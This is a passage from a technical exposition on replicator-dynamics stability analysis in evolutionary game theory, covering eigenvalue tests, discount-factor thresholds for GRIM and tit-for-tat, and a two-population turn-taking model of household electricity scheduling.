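|---|---|---|---|
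| GRIM | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| ALLD | 0.27 | −0.53 | 0.27 |
| ALLC | 0 | 0 | 0 |

and the table with 4 subtracted from every payoff gives exactly the same matrix. Its eigenvalues are −0.8, 0 and 0. Projection always turns the extra eigenvalue into zero, and Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to “Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics”*, advises ignoring the zero that belongs to the vector of ones. In this example only one of the two zeros is an artefact. The other belongs to ALLC and makes the test inconclusive, so one should remove exactly one zero from the list.

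The unprojected matrix requires the same care. Its eigenvalues at the ALLD state are −1, −1 and −0.3. One −1 is minus the average payoff, and the other is the growth rate of ALLC, which happens to be equal.

Some authors identify the extra eigenvalue by its eigenvector instead of using either remedy. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) studies a state in which n types have equal shares and finds an eigenvalue of −1/n whose eigenvector is the vector of ones. The analysis leaves out this eigenvalue because its eigenvector is perpendicular to the set of possible states. This works neatly because the shares are equal. At the GRIM state, the corresponding eigenvector was (1, 0, 0), and the vector of ones is only a left eigenvector.

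### When several strategies are in use

Many fixed points are mixtures. At a mixed fixed point, all the strategies in use earn the same payoff, but there may be other strategies that nobody uses. Section 4.3 of Sandholm's 2010 paper separates the two groups. Suppose that m of the n strategies are in use, and list them first. The Jacobian then divides into four blocks:

| | In use | Absent |
|---|---|---|
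| **In use** | B | C |
| **Absent** | 0 | D |

The lower left block is zero because an absent strategy's growth is proportional to its own share, so small changes in the other shares leave its growth at zero. For the same reason, D is diagonal, and each diagonal entry is an absent strategy's payoff minus the average payoff. Because the lower left block is zero, the eigenvalues of the whole matrix are the eigenvalues of B and the diagonal entries of D. Block C affects the path the population takes but not the eigenvalues.

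Block B is the Jacobian of the smaller game that contains only the strategies in use. It has m eigenvalues, including the extra eigenvalue, so m − 1 of them count. The absent strategies add n − m more, for a total of n − 1. The test therefore checks separately whether the mixture corrects itself when its proportions change and whether any absent strategy would earn more than the average.

With two strategies in use, the slope of x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂) settles the check on the mixture, where x is the share of strategy 1. At the mixture f₁ = f₂, so the only part of the slope that survives is

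x(1 − x)[(a₁₁ − a₂₁) − (a₁₂ − a₂₂)].

The bracket measures how strategy 1's advantage over strategy 2 changes as strategy 1 becomes more common. If it is negative, each strategy does better when it is rare, and the mixture is stable. The slope is 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5 at the earlier hawk-dove mixture, and 2/9 × 3 = +0.67 at the unstable Stag Hunt mixture with two thirds hunting stag.

### Cooperators and defectors who coexist

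*Evolution of cooperation in a three-strategy game combining snowdrift and stag hunt games* (Takesue, 2024) provides a case that needs both checks. Two players face a problem, and solving it is worth b to each. If both cooperate, each pays a cost c. A lone cooperator pays 2c, and the defector benefits for free. If both defect, they get nothing. These two options form the snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector. Takesue adds a third option, the individual solution, which protects only the player who chooses it. It has a cost s, between c and 2c, and always earns b − s. Experiments on shared problems had found that such an option reduces cooperation.

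| | Cooperate | Defect | Individual solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | b − 2c | b − 2c |
| Defect | b | 0 | 0 |
| Individual solution | b − s | b − s | b − s |

Without the individual solution, cooperators and defectors earn the same when the share of cooperators is (b − 2c)/(b − c). To test this mixture, Takesue drops the share of cooperators and obtains a 2 × 2 Jacobian with a zero in the lower left corner, as the block structure requires. One eigenvalue is the slope within the mixture,

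−c(b − 2c)/(b − c),

which is always negative because b is larger than 2c. The other is the transversal eigenvalue of the individual solution, which is its payoff minus the payoff in the mixture. It is negative when

(b − c)(s − c) > c².

Takesue illustrates both outcomes with c = 1. When b = 3.6 and s = 1.6, about 62% of the mixture cooperate and everyone earns about 2.22. The individual solution earns 2.00, so its eigenvalue is −0.22. The slope is also negative, at −0.62, so the mixture is stable. When b = 3 and s = 1.2, half the population cooperate and everyone earns 1.5. The individual solution earns 1.8, so its eigenvalue is +0.3, and the number of players who opt out of the shared problem doubles about every 2.3 units of time. The slope is still negative, at −0.5, so cooperators and defectors continue to balance each other, and an analyst who tested only those two strategies would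 have called the mixture stable.

Takesue also simulated 14,400 agents who could all meet each other, starting from the mixture. When the condition held, the shares of cooperators and defectors persisted. When it failed, almost everyone ended up choosing the individual solution. That state is stable in both examples because the individual solution is the unique best reply to itself.

A mixture can also fail both checks. *Evolution of cooperation with joint liability* (Wang, Su and Wang, 2021) models borrowers who share a lender. Cooperators repay a loan of c, defectors keep it, and punishers repay it and also pay to fine defectors. The lender stops lending after meeting too many defectors. While everyone still gets a loan, each punisher pays γ times the share of defectors to fine them, and each defector is fined β times the share of punishers. With c = 1, γ = 0.3 and β = 2, punishers and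 defectors earn the same when 57% of the population punish and 43% defect, if the lender tolerates that many defectors.

Wang and colleagues' formulas give this mixture eigenvalues of +0.57 and +0.13. The first is the slope within the mixture. It is positive because, as the share of punishers rises, defectors pay higher fines and punishers spend less on fining them. The second is the growth rate of ordinary cooperators, who repay their loans but save the 0.3 × 0.43 that punishers spend on fines. In the same model, a population of only cooperators and punishers has a transversal eigenvalue of c − βx for defectors, where x is the share of punishers. Defectors therefore decline if more than half the population punish. The other eigenvalue is zero, because cooperators and punishers earn the same when there are no defectors to fine.

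### Trace and determinant with three strategies

When three strategies are in use, dropping one share leaves a 2 × 2 matrix that usually has no convenient zeros. There is still no need to calculate the eigenvalues. Their sum is the trace of the matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, and their product is its determinant. Both real parts are negative exactly when

trace < 0 and determinant > 0.

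If the determinant is negative, one eigenvalue is positive and the other is negative, so the fixed point is a saddle, which the population approaches in one direction and leaves in another. If the determinant and trace are both positive, both eigenvalues have positive real parts. The test is inconclusive if the determinant is zero and the trace is not positive, or if the trace is zero and the determinant is positive, because at least one real part is then zero. The GRIM state has trace −0.8 and determinant 0, so the test is inconclusive there.

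These rules apply to the 2 × 2 matrix, not to the full 3 × 3 Jacobian, whose trace and determinant also include the extra eigenvalue, −f̄. Adding f̄ to the full trace gives the 2 × 2 trace, and dividing the full determinant by −f̄ gives the 2 × 2 determinant if f̄ is not zero.

Sandholm works through a game due to Zeeman, in which the three strategies have no particular interpretation:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
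|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When each strategy has a share of one third, all three earn 2/3, so this is a fixed point. Dropping strategy 3 leaves the matrix

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17/9 | 22/9 |
| 2 | −19/9 | −23/9 |

Its trace is −6/9 = −2/3 and its determinant is (−391 + 418)/81 = 1/3, so the fixed point is stable, even though one diagonal entry is positive. The eigenvalues are −1/3 ± 0.47i, so the population spirals inwards. One turn takes about 13.3 units of time, and by then the disturbance has shrunk to about 1% of its original size.

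With more strategies in use, a computer can find the eigenvalues, but a condition on payoffs sometimes makes that unnecessary. All the eigenvalues within the mixture have negative real parts if any movement of players among its strategies, including any combination of moves, lowers the payoffs of the strategies that gain players, on average, relative to those that lose them. Sandholm proves this with a lemma due to Hines. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zeeman's game violates it because the payoff of strategy 1 rises relative to that of strategy 3 when players move from 3 to 1. Without strategy 2, those two strategies would have a mixed fixed point with shares of 4/5 and 1/5, and its slope would be 0.16 × 5 = +0.8. Strategies 1 and 3 therefore cannot coexist stably on their own, although the mixture of all three strategies is stable.

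## From a negative eigenvalue to a minimum discount factor

In a repeated game, a transversal eigenvalue usually depends on the discount factor δ, because the invader's payoff does. The residents can withstand that invader when the eigenvalue is negative, so solving that condition for δ gives the minimum discount factor.

### GRIM against ALLD

An ALLD player among GRIM players earns T in the first round and P in every later round, while the residents always earn R. The eigenvalue is

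T(1 − δ) + δP − R,

which is negative when

δ > (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the eigenvalue is 2 − 4δ, so δ must exceed 1/2 for cooperation to be locally stable. If δ is the chance of another round, matches have to last more than two rounds on average.

| δ | Eigenvalue of ALLD | A small group of ALLD players | Share of ALLD at the mixed fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.4 | doubles every 1.7 units of time | none |
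| 0.5 | 0 | grows, but very slowly at first | 0% |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | halves every 1.7 units of time | 50% |
| 0.7 | −0.8 | halves every 0.87 units of time | 73% |

The last column shows what happens when the eigenvalue changes sign. GRIM and ALLD earn the same when the share of ALLD is (4δ − 2)/(3δ − 1), and this mixture is an unstable fixed point. A population with fewer defectors returns to GRIM, and one with more ends in universal defection. As δ falls to 1/2, the share of defectors in the mixture shrinks to zero and the fixed point merges with the GRIM state. Below 1/2 there is no mixed fixed point, and even a tiny group of defectors takes over.

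At exactly δ = 1/2, an ALLD player earns 3 against a GRIM player, the same as GRIM players earn against each other. But against an ALLD player, another ALLD player earns 1 and a GRIM player earns 0.5. The share y of defectors therefore grows at the rate 0.5y²(1 − y). It takes about 205 units of time to rise from 1% to 50%, compared with 11 at δ = 0.4.

The condition compares the one-time gain from defecting with the losses that follow. A player who defects in the first round gains T − R = 2. GRIM then defects in every later round, so the player gets R − P = 2 less per round than under continued cooperation. Together, the later rounds have δ/(1 − δ) times the weight of the first, which is 1.5 at δ = 0.6, so the defector loses 3 to gain 2.

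A player who cooperates for k rounds and then defects forever has an eigenvalue of δᵏ(2 − 4δ), which is negative for the same values of δ as the eigenvalue for ALLD. At δ = 0.7, the share of ALLD players halves every 0.87 units of time, but the share of players who defect only after ten rounds takes about 31 units to halve, because most of their payoff is the same as the residents'.

### TFT and an invader that alternates

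ALLD earns the same against TFT as against GRIM, since both cooperate once and then defect against it in every later round. If ALLD is the only possible invader, TFT also needs only δ > 1/2.

Unlike GRIM, TFT goes back to cooperating as soon as its opponent does, and this makes it possible to exploit TFT repeatedly. An alternator defects in the first round, cooperates in the second, and continues in this way whatever its opponent does. Against TFT it earns T, S, T, S and so on, or (T + δS)/(1 + δ) per round. Its eigenvalue is this payoff minus R, which is negative when

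δ > (T − R)/(R − S).

With the running payoffs, δ must exceed 2/3, so matches have to last more than three rounds on average.

| δ | Eigenvalue of ALLD | Eigenvalue of the alternator | TFT against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.571 | unstable |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.333 | unstable |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.125 | unstable |
| 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.059 | stable |

Against TFT, the alternator gains T − R = 2 in the round when it defects and loses R − S = 3 in the next, when it cooperates while TFT defects. The loss is discounted by δ, so at δ = 0.6 it counts as 1.8, which is less than the gain. The alternator then repeats these two moves, so the same comparison applies to every pair of rounds. Alternating does not work against GRIM, which never cooperates again after a defection. At δ = 0.6 an alternator earns 2.225 from GRIM, less than the 2.6 that ALLD earns.

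TFT therefore passes the test at δ = 0.6 when ALLD is the only other strategy in the table, but fails when the table also contains the alternator. With ALLD alone, TFT recovers whenever fewer than half the population defect. If alternators are also present, they grow to about half the population. A mixture of half TFT and half alternators earns 2.44, while ALLD earns 2.55 against it, so defectors can spread. The three strategies cannot coexist at a fixed point, and every population that starts with all three ends in universal defection.

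The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton derived both conditions for TFT in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981) and showed that no other invader adds a third. TFT's next move depends only on its opponent's last move, so the opponent always faces one of two situations, with TFT about to cooperate or about to defect. The future looks the same each time a situation recurs, so some best reply always makes the same choice in that situation. If this reply cooperates when TFT is about to cooperate, nobody ever defects. If it defects, it must then either keep defecting, as ALLD does, or cooperate once to regain TFT's cooperation, as the alternator does. More complicated patterns cannot beat the better of these two. At δ = 0.7, for example, a player who repeatedly defects twice and cooperates once earns 2.60 against TFT, between ALLD's 2.20 and the alternator's 2.94.

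Changing one payoff at a time shows which payoffs each condition depends on. TFT requires δ to exceed the larger of the two minimums, while GRIM requires it to exceed only the first.

| Payoffs | Minimum δ against ALLD | Minimum δ against the alternator |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| T rises to 6 | 3/5 | 1 |
| R rises to 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| P rises to 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| S falls to −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

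A larger temptation T makes both conditions harder to meet, and a larger reward R makes both easier. A larger P helps ALLD by making permanent punishment milder, but has no effect on the alternator, which never ends up in mutual defection with TFT. A lower S hurts the alternator, which gets S one round after each defection, when it cooperates and TFT defects, but has no effect on ALLD.

When T = 6, the minimum discount factor TFT needs to resist alternators reaches 1, so no δ below 1 is high enough. In that game T + S = 2R, so steady cooperation no longer yields a higher average payoff than taking turns. If T + S exceeds 2R, alternators can invade TFT at every δ.

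This matters for *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019), a study of competition between groups in which some members defect and the others play TFT or GRIM. It treats TFT and GRIM as interchangeable, which is correct when ALLD is the only other strategy. But in its main examples, the average payoff is highest when some members defect, which means that T + S is larger than 2R. In one example, equivalent to a game with T = 2.5, R = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −1, both strategies are stable against ALLD when δ exceeds 0.8. If alternators could also appear, GRIM would still be stable above 0.8, but TFT would be unstable at every δ.

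### When helping costs c and gives b

In the donation game, each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, with b > c > 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Both minimums become the same, and the condition for GRIM and for TFT is

δ > c/b.

The eigenvalue of ALLD is c − δb against either strategy, and that of the alternator against TFT is (c − δb)/(1 + δ). Both are negative exactly when δ, the weight of the next round, exceeds c/b, the ratio of cost to benefit. With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must exceed 1/3.

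The conditions coincide because helping lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the other player does. Each defection against TFT saves c now and loses b in the next round, a loss worth δb today. If one such defection lowers a player's total payoff, so does any number of them. But with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. The alternator defects only when TFT cooperates, so it gets the larger gain every time it defects.

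The condition is easy to remember in the donation game. The biologist Robert Trivers published a similar result in 1971, before Axelrod and Hamilton's paper, and credited it to Hamilton.

Other conditional cooperators can need more patience. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, tries to cooperate again after every round of mutual defection. ALLD therefore exploits it in every second round and earns b/(1 + δ) per round in the donation game. This is less than b − c when

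δ > c/(b − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the minimum δ rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the benefit is less than twice the cost, no δ is high enough. The strategy also fails with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, because ALLD earns more than 3 against it at every δ below 1.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived the same two conditions for artificial agents that learn from their own experience using Q-learning. This algorithm estimates the long-run reward of each move in each situation and usually chooses the move with the highest estimate, and δ is the weight it gives to future rewards. GRIM is a stable point of the learning process when δ > c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift is one when δ > c/(b − c). However, GRIM becomes unstable when δ is large and agents rarely try random moves. In simulations, agents reliably learned win-stay, lose-shift, which can return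 to cooperation after a mistake.

Players who never meet the same partner twice can face the same condition if they have information about each other. In one model in *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation*, a cooperator recognises a defector with probability q and then refuses to cooperate. The normalised payoffs are identical to those of TFT and ALLD in the repeated game, with q in place of δ. Geng and colleagues included both parameters, letting agents see a partner's reputation with probability q and discount future rewards by a factor δ. If agents always refuse to help partners with a bad reputation, helping those with a good one is stable when δq > c/b. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the benefit must be more than about 2.2 times the cost.

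### The same inequalities in repeated-game theory

Economists reached the same minimum for GRIM by asking whether a single player would gain by departing from an agreed way of playing. The folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any pair of average payoffs that gives both of them more than they would get from an equilibrium of the one-shot game. *Repeated Games* proves it with a strategy like GRIM, in which any departure leads to the one-shot equilibrium forever. Let v be the agreed payoff, u the payoff in the one-shot equilibrium, and d the most that a player can earn in a single round by departing from the agreement. No departure is profitable if

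δ > (d − v)/(d − u).

With d = 5, v = 3 and u = 1, this is again 1/2, which is also the limit for long lists of moves in Russell and colleagues' game with restarts.

The economic and evolutionary conditions agree because an invader's transversal eigenvalue is what an economist would call a deviator's gain. At a strict Nash equilibrium every deviation causes a loss, so all these eigenvalues are negative.

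The two can differ when a deviator earns exactly as much as the residents. A Nash equilibrium allows such ties, so GRIM is a Nash equilibrium against ALLD at δ = 1/2, even though defectors slowly take over the population there. *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* (Kuhn 2025) lists several stability conditions that treat ties differently. Axelrod's "collective stability" requires only that no invader earn more against the residents than they earn against each other, so it corresponds to δ ≥ 1/2. Maynard Smith's condition adds that if an invader ties, the residents must earn more against the invader than invaders earn against each other.

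Whether a population survives at the minimum discount factor therefore depends on this second comparison. At δ = 2/3, alternators earn 3 from TFT players, the same as TFT players earn from each other. But TFT players earn 2 from alternators, who earn only 1.8 from each other, so a small group of alternators still dies out. GRIM fails the same comparison with ALLD at δ = 1/2, because GRIM players earn 0.5 from ALLD players, who earn 1 from each other. GRIM also ties with ALLC at every δ, so no minimum discount factor makes GRIM a strict equilibrium once the payoff table includes ALLC.

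In Schlag's model, the charge for each internal state breaks the tie between GRIM and ALLC in favour of ALLC. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) describes a cooperative strategy that can survive such a charge. Its players defect for N rounds, then cooperate, and start again from the beginning if either of them departs from this pattern. They need every state they pay for, since the punishment is also the opening. When only the long-run average payoff counts, the strategy is a Nash equilibrium if the charge per state is at most

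[N(R − P) − (T − R)]/[N(N + 1)].

With the running payoffs, this limit is highest when N is 2 or 3, and equals 1/3. For N = 2, two such players each earn 3 per round, minus the charge for three states. An ALLD player exploits the strategy once every three rounds and earns 7/3 per round on average, minus the charge for one state, so ALLD does better when the charge per state exceeds 1/3.

Repeated-game theory often requires a strategy to remain worth following after a defection, which is called subgame perfection. GRIM has this property when δ is at least 1/2, because its punishment is mutual defection, and neither player can gain by being the only one to cooperate. TFT generally lacks it. Suppose that one of two TFT players defects by mistake. If the other punishes, they take turns exploiting each other, and the punisher earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Forgiving would earn the punisher 3 in every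 round. This is the same choice an alternator faces, and forgiving is better when δ > 2/3. So when δ is high enough to make TFT safe from alternators, its players would do better to forgive a mistake than to carry out the punishment that protects them.

The Jacobian does not reflect this problem because nobody defects in a population of TFT players, so there is nothing to punish. The problem does affect learners who sometimes make random moves. In Geng and colleagues' model, TFT is not an equilibrium at any δ. An agent whose partner plays TFT does better by switching to ALLC when δ > c/b and to ALLD when δ is lower.

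### Universal defection is stable too

Increasing δ can make cooperation stable, but it does not make universal defection unstable. Among ALLD players, a GRIM or TFT player earns S in the first round and P afterwards, so its eigenvalue is

−(1 − δ)(P − S).

This is negative for every δ below 1. The alternator's eigenvalue, −δ(P − S)/(1 + δ), is negative for every δ above 0, and ALLC's is always −(P − S). Any strategy that cooperates with ALLD in some round loses P − S in that round and gets nothing in return, so only strategies that never cooperate with ALLD can match its payoff.

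This stability does weaken as δ rises. With the running payoffs, a small share of GRIM players in a defecting population halves every 1.7 units of time at δ = 0.6, but only every 69 units at δ = 0.99, because the first-round loss hardly affects the average payoff when matches are long.

A population of GRIM and ALLD players therefore has one stable state when δ is at most 1/2 and two when δ is higher, in which case the starting shares determine which one the population reaches. The outcome remains ambiguous when more strategies are allowed. According to Kuhn, no strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma meets Maynard Smith's condition if every strategy may invade, but strategies with any level of cooperation from 0% to 100% can be collectively stable.

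The replicator equation is deterministic, so a population near universal defection stays there, but random variation can move it out. Geng and colleagues simulated agents that update their estimates from limited batches of experience. Some groups left universal defection and settled on cooperation, even though both were stable. In a one-shot Stag Hunt, the rate of these escapes fell exponentially as the batches grew.

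## A full example: two populations that take turns

GRIM and TFT players cooperate by making the same move in every round. In some games, two players do better by making different moves and swapping them each round. Perera and colleagues study such a game between two electricity users, or software agents acting for them. The game is small enough to test by hand, but analyzing it takes two populations, and that changes which fixed points can be stable.

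### Two households that want the same hours

Electricity costs more when many people use it at once, because the grid has to use more expensive generators. Perera and colleagues illustrate this with two households that each want to run a 5-kilowatt appliance for ten hours and prefer the same starting time. A kilowatt-hour costs $5 while one appliance is running and $10 while both are. If both households start at the preferred time, each pays $500. If one waits until the other has finished, each pays $250, but the one that waits also suffers an inconvenience worth $300. Waiting saves the pair $200 but leaves the household that waits $50 worse off.

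In the general version, each household chooses every day between its preferred time (P) and another time (A). Here P is a move, not the punishment payoff. The table gives the row player's cost.

| | Other chooses P | Other chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 + p | 2 + p |

A clash costs each household 1, and moving away costs 1 + p. Two households that both move away clash again at the new time, so each pays for the clash and for the inconvenience. We assume p lies between 0 and 1. If p were negative, a household would gladly make way for another, and there would be no dilemma. If p were above 1, a pair that avoided the clash would pay 1 + p in total, more than the 2 that a clashing pair pays. Subtracting $250 from the dollar costs above and dividing by $250 gives this table, with p = 0.2.

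P is cheaper whatever the other household does, so in a single round both choose it and pay 1. Both choosing A is the worst outcome in the table. They do best by taking turns, which costs each of them (1 + p)/2 a day on average. With p = 0.5, that is 0.75, or 25% less than when both choose P.

### Three strategies

The three letters of a strategy's name give its first move, its reply to P and its reply to A. PPP always stays at the preferred time. PPA starts there and then copies the other household's last move, as TFT does. APA also copies, but starts by moving away.

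When PPA meets APA, PPA chooses P and APA chooses A on the first day. Each then copies the other's previous choice, so they swap every day. Two PPA players always choose P, and two APA players always choose A. When APA meets PPP, it chooses A on the first day and P from then on, because PPP always chooses P. The normalised costs are below, with values for p = 0.5 and δ = 0.95.

| Cost to | against PPP | against PPA | against APA |
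|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | 1 | 1 | δ = 0.95 |
| PPA | 1 | 1 | δ(1 + p)/(1 + δ) = 0.731 |
| APA | 1 + p(1 − δ) = 1.025 | (1 + p)/(1 + δ) = 0.769 | 2 + p = 2.5 |

The two households that take turns pay different amounts because one moves away a day earlier, and earlier costs count for more.

Perera and colleagues list five pairs of strategies as Nash equilibria: PPP with itself, PPA with itself, PPP with PPA, and PPA with APA in either order. By their payoffs, PPA with itself and PPP with PPA are equilibria only when p is at least δ. If p is smaller, a household facing PPA pays (1 + p)/(1 + δ) with APA, which is less than the 1 it pays with PPP or PPA, so it would switch to APA.

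### Why one population is not enough

None of the three strategies takes turns with itself, so a single population in a pure state cannot take turns, however large δ is. The partners' first moves have to differ, and Perera and colleagues therefore use two populations, X and Y. Each match pairs a member of X with a member of Y, and the two populations can settle on different strategies.

Belonging to X or Y is a label that settles who goes first and does not affect anyone's costs. In the hawk-dove game, a similar label would be who arrived first at the prize. Fighting if first and retreating if second is a strict Nash equilibrium, even though arriving first neither raises the prize's value nor makes injury less likely. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that the evolutionarily stable outcomes of animal conflicts with such labels are exactly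 the strict, symmetric correlated equilibria of the unlabelled game. In a correlated equilibrium, players act on signals from a common source.

### The four eigenvalues

Let x be the list of strategy shares in population X, y the list in Y, and A the cost table multiplied by −1. The two-population replicator equations are

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − y·Ax].

Here (Ay)ᵢ is the payoff of strategy i against population Y, and x·Ay is the average payoff in X. Each strategy competes with the others in its own population but earns its payoff against the other population.

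In the state (PPA, APA), everyone in X plays PPA and everyone in Y plays APA. Each population has two absent strategies, so there are four transversal eigenvalues. Because each payoff is the negative of a cost, each eigenvalue equals the residents' cost minus the invader's cost.

| Invader | Invader's cost | Residents' cost | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| APA in X | 2 + p | δ(1 + p)/(1 + δ) | −(2 + p + δ)/(1 + δ) |
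| PPP in X | δ | δ(1 + p)/(1 + δ) | δ(p − δ)/(1 + δ) |
| PPP in Y | 1 | (1 + p)/(1 + δ) | (p − δ)/(1 + δ) |
| PPA in Y | 1 | (1 + p)/(1 + δ) | (p − δ)/(1 + δ) |

The first eigenvalue is always negative, because an APA player in X would clash with the residents of Y every day. The other three are negative exactly when p < δ. Perera and colleagues get the same four values by dropping one share from each population and differentiating the remaining four equations. The state (APA, PPA) has the same eigenvalues with X and Y swapped.

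The condition p < δ compares two consecutive days. A household that moves away loses p more today than if it had clashed, but tomorrow it loses 0 instead of 1, which is worth δ today. The residents first move away on the first day in Y and on the second day in X, so the eigenvalue for PPP in X has an extra factor of δ. For the two households with appliances, where p = 0.2, taking turns is stable when δ is above 0.2.

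With p = 0.5, the eigenvalues are as follows.

| δ | APA in X | PPP in X | PPP in Y, PPA in Y | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −2.07 | +0.029 | +0.071 | unstable |
| 0.51 | −1.99 | −0.0034 | −0.0066 | stable |
| 0.95 | −1.77 | −0.219 | −0.231 | stable |

A small group of PPP players in X halves every 3.2 units of time at δ = 0.95 and every 205 units at δ = 0.51.

The full Jacobian for all six shares also has one extra eigenvalue for each population, to be discarded as before. These two eigenvalues are positive because the payoffs are negative, and at δ = 0.95 they are 0.731 and 0.769.

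### Stable but seldom reached

Perera and colleagues ran the two-population equations from 1,000 random starting points for each value of δ, with p = 0.5. At δ = 0.51, most runs ended in mixtures of PPP and PPA, in which everyone chooses the preferred time every day and gets a lower payoff because of the clash. At δ = 0.95, a larger proportion of runs than at δ = 0.51 ended with one population playing PPA and the other APA. Turn-taking passes the Jacobian test at both values, so the test alone does not explain the difference.

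The explanation lies in what APA earns when few others play it. Suppose that a share v of population Y plays PPA and the rest play PPP. A rare APA player in X then gains (δ − p)/(1 + δ) from each PPA partner, compared with always choosing P, and loses p(1 − δ) to each PPP partner by moving away once for nothing. Its growth rate is

v(δ − p)/(1 + δ) − (1 − v)p(1 − δ),

which is positive when

v > p(1 − δ²)/[δ(1 − pδ)].

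With p = 0.5, APA spreads in one population only if the PPA share in the other exceeds 97% at δ = 0.51, or 10% at δ = 0.95. If half of Y plays PPA, the share of APA players in X halves every 5.8 units of time at δ = 0.51 and doubles every 6.7 units at δ = 0.95.

A random starting point usually contains a fair number of APA players, but they do badly against each other. If all three strategies start with equal shares at δ = 0.51, an APA player pays 1.58 a day and the others about 0.84, so APA soon becomes rare. It can then recover only if PPA makes up almost all of the other population. PPA has an advantage over PPP because it can take turns with APA, but at δ = 0.51 this advantage is only 0.001 a day at the start, and it disappears along with the APA players. At δ = 0.95, the advantage starts at 0.073 a day, and PPA needs to reach only 10% of the other population for APA to recover.

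When p < δ, the mixtures of PPP and PPA do not form a stable set either. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the condition for a set of fixed points to attract every nearby state in a two-population game. All its members must be Nash equilibria, and if one population can switch to an equally good reply, the set must also contain the resulting state. PPP players can switch to PPA without lowering their payoff, and if enough of them do so, APA becomes the better reply in the other population. The set therefore has an edge from which the populations can leave. At δ = 0.51, this edge is so far from most mixtures that few runs reach it.

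### A bonus for taking turns

Perera and colleagues try to make cooperation more likely by changing the reward a software agent learns from. The agent receives a bonus if it has paid more than its best reply would have cost and both its own cost and the population's are below average. To calculate the bonus, the agent needs only total demand and prices, not the identities or preferred times of the other households.

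The bonus lowers the table's costs for PPA against APA and for APA against PPA by Ω(1 − δ). At the turn-taking state, only the residents receive it, so each of the four eigenvalues falls by Ω(1 − δ). With Ω = 100, the reduction is 49 at δ = 0.51 and 5 at δ = 0.95, compared with costs of at most 2.5 in the original table. With the bonus, the simulated populations converged to turn-taking at both values of δ, and each population was equally likely to be the one playing APA.

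A much smaller bonus would be enough for stability. Any Ω of at least 1 makes all four eigenvalues negative for every p and δ below 1. But a larger bonus makes it easier for APA to spread. At δ = 0.51, the PPA share that APA needs in the other population falls from 97% to 33% with Ω = 1 and to 0.5% with Ω = 100.

The bonus changes what the agent learns but not what its user pays. If δ is below p, the agent may learn to take turns even though its user would prefer not to, at least if δ measures the user's patience. With δ = 0.4 and p = 0.5, for example, the household that moves away first has a normalised cost of 1.07, compared with 1 if both households always choose their preferred time.

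Perera and colleagues also tested the bonus in a fuller model of the electricity market, on agents that scheduled appliances using reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error. Without the bonus, selfish agents did poorly. With six households, the highest cost over 130 test days was more than double the highest under the best possible schedule. With the bonus, two agents with one appliance each learned to alternate, and their total cost fell sharply. Two agents with two appliances each found the better of two Nash equilibria more often than without it. In both experiments, the agent's own cost had a weight of 1% in the learning signal, and the bonus had a weight of 99%.

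### When only one side adopts

Software of this kind would not reach every household at once, so Perera and colleagues also ran the equations with the bonus in one population only. If only Y has the bonus, the two eigenvalues for Y at (PPA, APA) fall by Ω(1 − δ), but the two for X stay the same. One of X's eigenvalues is δ(p − δ)/(1 + δ), so stability still requires p < δ. If households are too impatient to meet this condition, no bonus for Y alone can stabilise turn-taking, however large.

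If p < δ, the bonus affects who goes first. At δ = 0.51, APA can spread among adopters once 0.5% of the non-adopters play PPA, while it can spread among non-adopters only if 97% of the adopters play PPA. The adopters are therefore more likely to end up moving away first, and they bear a larger part of the cost.

| δ | Adopters, playing APA | Non-adopters, playing PPA | Everyone, if nobody takes turns |
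|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.993 | 0.507 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.769 | 0.731 | 1 |

Both sides pay less than they would without cooperation. Perera and colleagues conclude that adopting the software is feasible even if others do not, and note that non-adopters can benefit more than adopters when δ is low. Judging by the table, this free-riding could be a serious obstacle. At δ = 0.51, an adopter who always moves first saves less than 1%, while its partner saves almost half. If both sides adopt, each is equally likely to move first, and each side's expected cost is 0.75. A household whose partners have already adopted would therefore do better not to adopt.

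### The same mixture in one population and in two

If households could not tell which population they belonged to, PPA and APA players would have to mix. Let z be the share of APA, with no PPP players present. APA's payoff minus PPA's payoff is

(δ − p)/(1 + δ) − 2z,

so the two strategies earn the same when

z = (δ − p)/[2(1 + δ)].

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, z is 11.5%. In one population, the slope at this point is −2z(1 − z) = −0.204, so the proportions return to it after a small change. If there are too many APA players, they clash with each other more often and their share falls. PPP cannot invade, since its transversal eigenvalue is −0.025. The mixture is therefore locally stable, but it produces very little cooperation. Only about 20% of random pairs consist of a PPA and an APA player, and the average cost is 0.969, compared with 0.75 for two populations that take turns.

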